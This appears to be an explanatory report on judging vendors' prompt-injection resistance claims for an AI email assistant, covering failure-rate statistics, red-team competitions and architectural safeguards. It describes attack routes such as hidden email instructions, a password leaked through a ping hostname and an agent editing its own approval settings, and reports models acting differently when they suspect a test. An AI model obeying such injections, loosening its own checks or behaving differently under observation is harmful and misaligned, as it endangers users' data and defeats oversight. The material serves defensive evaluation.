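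The correction is also unreliable when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction's denominator then approaches zero, so small errors in measuring the judge's accuracy produce very wide intervals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected estimate and a way to narrow it by choosing which examples people label.

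Some judges miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a model checking the work of agents that handle transactions caught about 20% of failure patterns. If the email assistant's judge caught only that share of failures, the limit would rise from 10% to 50%. The paper concludes that, without independent human data, a 0% failure rate reported by a judge puts no limit on the true rate. That is correct when nobody has measured how many failures the judge catches, because it might miss all of them.

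The email assistant's testers can avoid much of this by using a program as the judge. If the attacker's goal is to send a file to an outside address, the program can check every outgoing message for that file. It will rarely be wrong about a message, but it could miss a leak through a calendar invitation or a web link.

### What a rate means in use

If the assistant fails with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it fails at least once in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At 1% per try, the chance over 100 tries is 63%, as already calculated for the injection filter.

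| Failure rate per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |

If an assistant resists 99% of attacks, a patient attacker will probably defeat it within a hundred emails. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many tries the attacker gets before someone notices and what a successful attack can do.

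An average rate can also hide how predictable the failures are. One assistant might fail 1% of the time on every attack email, while another always fails on one email in a hundred and never on the rest. Both have a failure rate of 1%, and an attacker who sends 100 different emails has about a 63% chance of at least one success against either. But an attacker who finds an email that works against the second assistant will succeed every time they reuse it. Testers who send each email once can't distinguish the two assistants, which is the best reason to repeat the attacks that succeed.

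### Claims of one in 100,000

By the rule of three, a vendor that claims a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 test runs without a failure, since 3/300,000 is 1 in 100,000. The runs also have to be independent, and few vendors could write 300,000 substantially different attacks.

Judging the outputs may cost more than generating them. Pieces Technologies advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 for its medical summaries. At five minutes per summary, a clinician would need 25,000 hours to check 300,000 of them. A cheaper automated judge would have to be extremely accurate, because one false alarm per 10,000 summaries would produce about 30 apparent failures.

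Smaller tests support much weaker claims. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation of an OpenAI model that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate could still be about 0.1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a test that finds no failures can be strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur compares how well such a result fits a low failure rate and one twice as high. With 520 prompts, the size of a common public benchmark, finding no failures favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

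### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

Several research groups have looked for ways to estimate rare failure rates without hundreds of thousands of runs. One approach is to measure how attacks' success rate grows with the number of attempts, then extrapolate. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues found that the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards grows predictably with repeated attempts, following a power law. For a single prompt with a fixed success rate, the chance of never succeeding shrinks exponentially, but a benchmark mixes prompts with very different rates, and the most resistant ones slow the overall growth.

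*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small test can miss. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Its single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. With that many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer for 63% of requests that had none. But the study's judge found harmful answers for only 18% of requests to another model, Olmo 3 7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the Llama result.

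The 2024 power law describes a whole benchmark. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the most dangerous prompt a model will meet after release. They estimate each test prompt's probability *p* of producing the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is tiny, and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. Extending the line from the worst prompt in 1,000 gives a forecast for the worst in 100,000.

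The method assumes that the scores of the worst prompts follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail, and that prompts used after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. In a test on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the score of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). About a third of the forecasts were too low.

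Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate but doesn't count other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its forecasts had much smaller errors. They were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

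In importance sampling, the tester samples from a version of the model altered to fail often, then corrects the measured failure rate for the change. Suppose the altered model fails once in ten runs, and each failing answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from it as from the real model. The real model's failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, while Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change its weights.

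The importance-sampling correction can be badly wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. Reichherzer and colleagues observed this with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model they had trained to write more secure code. They made it fail more often by reversing the changes that training had made to its token probabilities. On one coding task, the altered model never produced the faulty programs that the real model occasionally wrote, and importance sampling put the failure rate at about one-eightieth of the true figure. Their own method, ALE, measures how fast the failure rate changes as they amplify it, then extrapolates back to the real model. Its estimate was 31% too high on that task and too low by a factor of eight on another.

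| Method | Access needed | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | Five small open-weight models | Matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights | Two small models, with events as rare as 1 in a billion | Over 800 times more efficient on average than direct sampling in the rarest, most verifiable cases |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | Qwen3-8B on short pieces of code, with failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three of direct counts |

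In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures without altering the model. They pause it partway through many answers, copy the ones that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the total probability stays the same. They use signals from inside the model to choose which answers to copy. They prove that the estimate is unbiased whatever the choice, although a poor choice makes it less precise.

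*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimating a failure rate can hide a real failure, while overestimating it creates false alarms or wastes auditors' effort. It proposes a way of scoring estimation methods that reflects these consequences. For a buyer deciding whether to connect an assistant to its email, an underestimate is the more serious error.

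The buyer of the email assistant can't use most of these methods, because they require access to the model's internals. If the vendor rents its model, it may not have that access either. The model's developer does, but it would be testing the model without the vendor's filter, tools and standing instructions. The methods that require this access also mostly estimate how often the model fails on a fixed prompt, so they are little help in predicting how often an attacker will find a better one.

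### Inputs outside the test

These limits apply only to the kinds of input that the testers used. Suppose they sent the assistant plain-text emails and found an upper limit of 1% on the attack success rate, but 5% of real attacks arrive in attachments, which nobody tested. In the worst case, every attachment attack works and the overall limit is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Another million plain-text runs would reduce the first term to almost zero but leave the 5% unchanged. Once attackers learn that attachments work, they will use them for more than 5% of attacks, and the overall success rate could then approach 100%.

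Even ordinary untested inputs can produce harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one request to the open-weight model Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

A vendor can also invalidate the limit by fixing the failures it finds. If six of 300 attacks succeed and the vendor adjusts the assistant until all 300 fail, the second run isn't a clean statistical test, because the vendor has fitted the assistant to those attacks. A valid retest needs new attacks. Kaur accordingly sets three requirements. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those the model will receive in use, and good results must carry over to inputs that weren't in the test.

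Better attacks can provide more evidence than additional runs. Kaur gives an example with invented numbers, in which a team of attackers defeats a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. A single failed attempt by the team is then nine times as likely against the strong system as against the weak one. A fixed set of prompts that succeeds 0.1% of the time against the weak system and 0.05% against the strong one would need about 4,400 runs without a success to provide the same evidence.

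## What red-team results show

Red-teaming provides the most direct evidence about the vendor's claim that the email assistant resists 99% of prompt injections. But testers can honestly report very different rates for the same product, because the rate depends on who attacks, how many tries they get and what counts as a success.

### How a red-team exercise works

The vendor and the testers first agree on a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they control and what they want. For the email assistant, the obvious attacker is a stranger who can send mail to an employee, can't see the mailbox, and wants the assistant to forward a confidential file. Testing a different attacker may give a very different result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through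 the chat, and higher rates when they came through tools and external content, as they would with an email assistant.

The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes trying each planted attack on many different conversation histories, because a real attacker doesn't know what the user has been discussing. Tests of the email assistant should likewise require attacks to work in mailboxes the attacker has never seen.

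Testers then need some level of access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the whole model, those who see its scores for possible outputs, and those who see only what it writes. A stranger emailing the assistant may see even less, because its replies may go only to the employee. Testers often get more access than such a stranger, and the paper recommends telling human testers about every defence in the system. This is sensible because a vendor can't count on its design staying secret, and testers hired for two weeks have much less time than a patient attacker.

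The attempt budget is the number of tries the testers get in each scenario. A scenario is one task with one goal for the attacker, such as summarising an inbox in which the attacker has sent a message asking for a file. Testers who use fixed attacks send a prepared list and record the results, which takes little effort and is easy to repeat. In an adaptive attack, they study each failure and revise the attack to suit the defence they are testing.

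In red-team tests, a judge decides which attempts succeeded. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts against two Anthropic models, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Every apparent success was judged again independently, which removes false alarms but does not recover successes that the first judgment missed.

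Finally, the vendor fixes what the testers found and they test again, using new attacks as well as the old ones.

### The 2025 agent competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public red-teaming exercise in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplace scenarios. They didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw the result of each attempt immediately and could revise their attack.

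An automated judge ruled first, and human experts could review its decisions on appeal. Appeals help catch successful attacks that the judge missed, because a participant who is wrongly denied a prize has good reason to complain.

Participants in the competition made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded. Zou and colleagues mainly count by user session, which gives an average success rate of 12.7%. The rate by target behaviour (a specific thing the agent must not do) was 100%, because every model eventually failed on every one.

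The route of the attack also made a large difference:

| Type of failure | Attacker types to the agent | Attack hidden in material the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The right-hand column matters most for the email assistant's buyer. A vendor that tested only what employees type could report a much lower rate without mentioning incoming mail.

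The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attack per behaviour produced violations on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks brought most models close to 100%. These figures don't measure how likely a newly written attack is to succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked on at least one model. But attackers can reuse each other's work in the same way. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones, so someone could develop an attack on a different product and then send it to the email assistant.

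These models are now old, and they were not all tested under the same conditions. OpenAI's o3, for example, joined the competition late, which may have inflated its rate.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

Newer models may resist the competition's attacks because their developers have added defences. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against an attacker who adapts. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

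The attackers included programs that improved their attempts by trial and error, as well as people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand because automated judges can also be fooled.

| Defence | How it works | Earlier or fixed-attack result | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the text with special delimiters | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
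| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden instruction to detect tampering | Almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case |

The email assistant's vendor puts markers around incoming mail, which is much the same idea as Spotlighting. If its testers replayed a fixed list of old attacks, they could truthfully report 99% resistance even if adaptive attackers would defeat the assistant nearly every time.

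Filters did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four tested and 71% of the time against the fourth. However, the attacking program had access to each filter's confidence score, which helped it identify which changes worked. A stranger sending email wouldn't normally have that information. Human attackers still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest filter setting.

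Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker, but keeping it secret offers limited protection. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time on a different request and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% with the full design.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This is a good reason to include people in a red team, but the human figure combines many people's attempts, so it doesn't mean that any one person would have succeeded every time.

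Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers generous resources, which defenders of these products could object to. They tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately did not study how much effort it took. A defence that forces an attacker to use days of computing time is worth having even if it eventually fails, and the researchers accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks. But a vendor that claims 99% resistance without naming an attacker is claiming more than that its product slows attackers down or stops unsophisticated ones.

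### Different rates for the same model

Developers of large models publish some of their red-team results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives unusually detailed figures for prompt injection. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1; Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. The "safeguards" in the table are additional software that looks for injections in what the model reads and, in the browser test, also blocks dangerous actions.

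| Test | Extra safeguards | Success by attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, 200 tries in each of 14 scenarios | Off | 0.07% | 14% |
| Browser, 10 tries in each of 110 scenarios | Off | 2.64% | 9% |
| Browser, same attacks | On | 0% | 0% |
| Coding, 200 tries in each of 40 scenarios | Off | 9.26% | 78% |
| Coding, same attacker | On | 2.05% | 45% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Off | 56.87% | 95% |
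| Coding, stronger attacker | On | 12.80% | 90% |

In the computer-use test, where the model operates a graphical interface, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario. Anthropic could truthfully report either that 99.93% of attacks failed or that an attack succeeded in one in every seven scenarios.

The number of attempts allowed has a similar effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A vendor using Opus 4.5 could therefore have reported either 95% or 37% resistance, depending on whether it counted one attempt or 100.

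A buyer can't reliably calculate one of these figures from another. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, but Gray Swan measured 63%. The scenarios evidently differ in difficulty, so testers have to run all 100 attempts to learn the success rate.

Results also depend on the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, even without safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

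The largest difference came from improving the attacker. Gray Swan trained its usual automated attacker against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones. It later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The model, the 40 coding scenarios and the budget of 200 tries were the same.

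Anthropic describes both attackers as deliberately permissive tests, since they practise on the same scenarios they are later scored on. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and each attempt risks detection. These differences are a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast. They matter less for the email assistant, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise in private, although the attacker still can't see the victim's mailbox.

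A red-team result reported under one model's name can partly reflect another model's behavior. When Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the first coding test, the older model handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the second test, all the successful attacks again came through the older model. Fable 5.1 may be much more robust than its headline rate suggests, but the requests that set off the filter may also have been the more dangerous ones. Either way, a buyer of the whole product is exposed to both models.

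### Clean reports and successful attacks

A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw. If a tester's email makes the assistant forward a password file to an outside address, the vendor can replay the email, find out why it worked and estimate the damage it could do. The buyer doesn't need to know how skilled the tester was or how many earlier attempts failed to take the flaw seriously.

Readers still need to check whether the judge was right that the file left the company and whether the tester attacked the product as customers use it. In Anthropic's browser test, 29 attacks succeeded with the safeguards off and none with them on. The 29 successes show that the model is unsafe to rely on alone, but not that the complete product has the same flaw.

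A clean report is harder to interpret, because the product may be robust or the testers may have been weak. Most of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had good results until they were tested against stronger attackers, so the earlier results did little to distinguish good defences from bad ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defence robust. The best evidence it can provide is that a good tester tried as hard as possible to break the defence and failed.

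Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) to say that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

A clean result is more informative when the attackers are skilled, so a report should describe the testers' record against similar products. That record is easy to include and more useful to the buyer than a long list of attack categories.

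### Scope and selective publication

Vendors usually pay for red-team exercises and decide what the testers may attack. The email assistant's vendor might exclude attachments because the feature is new, or shared files because they belong to another team. Neither decision is necessarily dishonest, but a buyer who reads "no successful injections" may not realise that the testers never tried those routes.

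A vendor can make its results look much better by publishing only some of them. On a shared benchmark that Gray Swan runs, attackers with 15 tries against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other tools. Anthropic gives all three figures and the overall rate of 1.0%, but a less candid company could have published only the 0.0%. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 4.8 also separated results by type of task, while other developers' cards did not.

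News coverage adds another round of selection. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on, and that the success rate was 3.7% without them. In September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded at least once in each of 40 coding scenarios against the same model, again with safeguards on. Both results can be correct, because the tasks and attackers differed. But a buyer who remembered only the July headline would greatly overestimate how well Opus 5 resists prompt injection in general.

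Publishing red-team results can also hurt candid vendors. A company that hires a strong red team and reports that 57% of attacks succeeded looks worse than a competitor that replays old attacks and reports 1%. If buyers choose the lower number, they reward the vendor with the weaker test. They can avoid this by asking each vendor for the scope and result of every red-team exercise from the past year, including unpublished ones.

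### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-designed exercise may not predict a model's behaviour in real use if the model acts differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any of its other recent models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

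A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters mainly if it changes what the model does, and Anthropic has some evidence that it sometimes does. Its researchers used tools that read the model's internal states during behavioural audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The judge found such a connection in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures come from a LessWrong critique by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, whose main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

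That complaint matters for prompt injection, although the audits examined the model's conduct more broadly. If a model behaves more carefully when a situation looks like a test, the measured attack success rate will be too low. The rate could also be too high, because forwarding a fake password does no harm, and a model might do it more readily when the mailbox looks fake. A buyer who doesn't know the direction of the error can't correct the rate.

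To check whether the model behaves more safely when it suspects a test, the email assistant's testers could send the same attacks to two mailboxes, one obviously artificial and one closely modelled on a real employee's. If the attacks succeed equally often in both, the buyer has less reason to worry, though the model might still recognise both as tests. Comparing the runs in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't wouldn't settle this, because clumsy attacks are more likely both to arouse suspicion and to fail. Suspicion could therefore appear to make the model safer even if it had no effect.

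According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's sources of evidence besides these tests include monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research on the model's internal workings.

### Using shared tests to compare models

Despite these criticisms, a test can be useful for comparing models even when its rates don't predict real attacks. If two models face the same attacks, with the same budget and judge, the one that fails ten times as often is probably less robust. Buyers need shared tests to make such comparisons because developers' own figures often measure different things. VentureBeat noted this problem when it compared Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's for GPT-5.

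Gray Swan's benchmark is the best current example. It uses attacks from public competitions that worked on several models, and it covers harms such as data leaks and unwanted payments. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results Anthropic published for Opus 5, and Anthropic's September card gives results from a later edition:

| Model | Edition | Success within 15 tries |
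|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | September | 9.2% |

In the September edition, the rate with one try was 0.1% for Fable 5.1 and 0.4% for Opus 5. Most of the other companies' models had rates between 24% and 53% within 15 tries. Anthropic has an interest in publishing a comparison that favors its models, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

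Repeated tests also show that models have improved, at least against the attacks tested. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in a version of the benchmark built from the 2025 competition, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's failure rate stayed close to zero even with 100 attempts. SecurityWeek reports that in an older test that used email, one kind of adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

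However, results are comparable only within one edition of the test. The test changed between July and September, so the results don't establish that Opus 5 became easier to attack, although it appears more than twice as easy to attack in September. Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and Gray Swan now tests with Anthropic's standard blocking filters on. It also leaves out models that participants had attacked in recent competitions, because attacks written for a particular model put it at a disadvantage. Other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards.

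Model rankings also change with the attacker. In the coding test without safeguards, the original attacker had a success rate of 2.68% against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker reversed that order, succeeding at a rate of 90.93% against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. A ranking based on weak attacks may therefore mislead a buyer who is worried about strong ones.

Developers could also make their models resist a benchmark's particular attacks without much improving their resistance to other attacks. For this reason, Zou and colleagues planned to keep their leaderboard private and refresh it with attacks from new competitions.

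A shared benchmark can help the email assistant's buyer judge the vendor's choice of model, but it can't establish how often attacks succeed against the assistant itself, because Gray Swan didn't test the vendor's product.

### What a red-team report must state

Before relying on a red-team report, the buyer should be able to find the following details in it. The buyer should also be able to find them for the tests behind a certificate such as AIUC-1.

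| Item | What the email assistant's report should state |
|---|---|
| Product tested | Dates, model version, standing instructions, tools, any fallback model, and whether the filter was on |
| Threat model | A stranger who can send email, can't see the mailbox and wants a confidential file |
| Routes | Whether testers attacked message text, attachments, shared files and calendar invitations, and which routes they left out |
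| Testers and access | Who they were, what they had broken before, how long they had, and what they knew about the defences |
| Attacks | How many different attacks they used, and whether they revised the ones that failed |
| Budget | The number of tries in each scenario |
| Definition of success | Whether a message counts when the assistant drafts it but the mail server holds it for approval |
| Judge | The program or person that checked each run, and how often it was wrong |
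| Results | Raw counts by attempt and by scenario, for each route |
| Unreported work | Other exercises, discarded runs and early stops |
| Retest | What the vendor fixed, and whether testers then tried new attacks |
| Realism | How closely the test mailbox resembled a real one, and any signs that the model suspected a test |
| Interests | Who paid, who set the scope and who could veto publication |

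The configuration needs particular care because even specialists get it wrong. Gray Swan found that some runs in earlier Anthropic cards were labelled as having the model's extended reasoning switched off when it was on, because a default setting had changed.

It is easy to overlook how a red-team report defines a successful attack. Suppose an injected instruction makes the assistant draft a message with a password file attached, and the server holds the message until an employee approves it. Someone testing the model would count this as a successful attack, while someone testing the whole product might not. The report should give both success rates, because the rate for the model shows how often the company's safety would depend on an employee noticing the attack.

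With these details, the buyer can work out what the vendor's 99% means. Suppose adaptive testers made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 80 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. The assistant resisted 99% of attempts, as the vendor claims, but testers got through at least once in 14 of the 40 scenarios, or 35%. If 70 of the 80 successes came through attachments, the buyer could ask the vendor to stop the assistant from opening attachments until new attacks on that route fail as well.

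## What the system's architecture can prove

The vendor claims that no mail leaves the company without a person's approval. This claim is about the system's architecture, so an assessor can check it without estimating an attack success rate. They can read and test the rule that blocks unapproved mail as they would any other program.

### The argument and its premises

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats an app. The model can request any action, but a small piece of conventional code, called a reference monitor, allows or refuses each request under a fixed policy. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) assumes an attacker who fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments. A restriction that holds under that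 assumption holds regardless of how often prompt injection succeeds.

Attackers used to type database commands into web forms. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's text, rather than by getting better at spotting hostile text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the same fix doesn't work inside a language model, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. The code around the model has to separate them instead.

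The argument depends on three premises:

- The assessor knows every route to the forbidden action.
- Something other than a model enforces the restriction.
- The running system matches the design.

Vendors can easily miss a route by which data can leave a system. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but not before "ping", which checks whether a computer is reachable. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent leak a password by putting it in the name of the computer to look up. A vendor can reduce this risk by blocking all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations, so that routes it missed are closed by default.

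Enforcement outside the model also means the model can't change the rules. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, so an injected instruction could make it add commands to the list of those that ran without approval. A second language model that screens the assistant's actions doesn't satisfy the premise either, because it can also make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker.

The running system may differ from its design diagram. Suppose the email assistant's diagram shows an approval service between the assistant and the mail server, but a password from an early prototype still lets the assistant log in to the server directly. Only an inspection or test of the real system would reveal that direct login. The assessor also needs to confirm that the code they reviewed is the code in use, and hardware attestation can help with this.

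If any premise fails, the claim can fail completely. An assistant that resists 98% of attacks instead of the promised 99% is still fairly close to the vendor's claim, but one unguarded route gives an attacker who controls the assistant a reliable way out.

### Least privilege and tenant isolation

The simplest restriction is to give the assistant less access. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues recommend in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that an agent never have more access than its user, and less where possible. An assistant that answers a salesperson's questions about prices could have access to the price lists but not to the rest of the salesperson's files. An injected instruction to find passwords in those files would then fail because the assistant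 couldn't open them.

Tenant isolation keeps one customer's data away from another's. The vendor may serve 1,000 companies from the same servers, with one search tool for all of them. If the model chooses which company's files the tool searches, an injected instruction can make it choose a different company. If the tool instead takes the company from the employee's login, the model cannot change it. An assessor can test this with two trial accounts by requesting the second account's file from the first.

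### Human approval

An approval has to apply to one particular message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to compare two versions of an approval step. In the weaker version, the user's approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. If an injected instruction takes effect after the user approves a reply but before the agent sends it, the agent can use that approval to send private data instead of the approved reply.

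In the stronger version, the user approves the exact message. Dongol proves that this stops the leak if the attacker sees only the content and order of the messages. An attacker who can also time them may learn whether the private data matched the approved reply, which is a much smaller leak. The email assistant's server should therefore record the recipients, text and attachments that the employee approved, and reject the message if any of them has changed.

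This establishes that somebody approved the message, but not that they read it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

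An attacker can also exploit an employee's fatigue by making the agent request approval repeatedly. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) proposes a fixed approval budget to limit this. Suppose the employee has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving each malicious request. After 100 requests, the attacker has a 99% chance of at least one approval. If the system blocks the agent after five requests, the chance is 23%.

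Better approval prompts may help too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a review screen that restates what the user wanted and shows the combined consequence of the agent's actions. People who used it made fewer unsafe approvals and decided faster than people who saw the same evidence as a log, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in unsafe approvals.

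Some products now ask users to approve fewer actions. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, notes that Claude Code's "auto mode" is now the default on several plans. In this mode, a model assesses many actions that a user would otherwise have to approve. If the email assistant's vendor made a similar change, the architecture would no longer prove the approval claim, so a buyer should ask whether any setting lets a model approve messages.

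### Private data, untrusted content and outward communication

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content for the agent to read the private data and send it out through the external channel.

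Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session. If it needs all three, it must run under human supervision or another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. It includes changing things as well as communicating, so it covers an injected instruction to delete a customer's messages.

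The email assistant has all three properties. Meta works through a similar product and gives three ways to remove one of them:

- The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders.
- It has no access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The first two would make the assistant nearly useless to a salesperson who answers strangers' questions from internal files. That leaves the approval step, and Meta warns that the design can still fail if a user confirms without looking.

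Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the internet and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. Dongol's proofs show that this switch is safe only if the agent starts with nothing private in its memory. Otherwise, an attacker's text could cause the agent to leak private data from an earlier session while it can still send messages.

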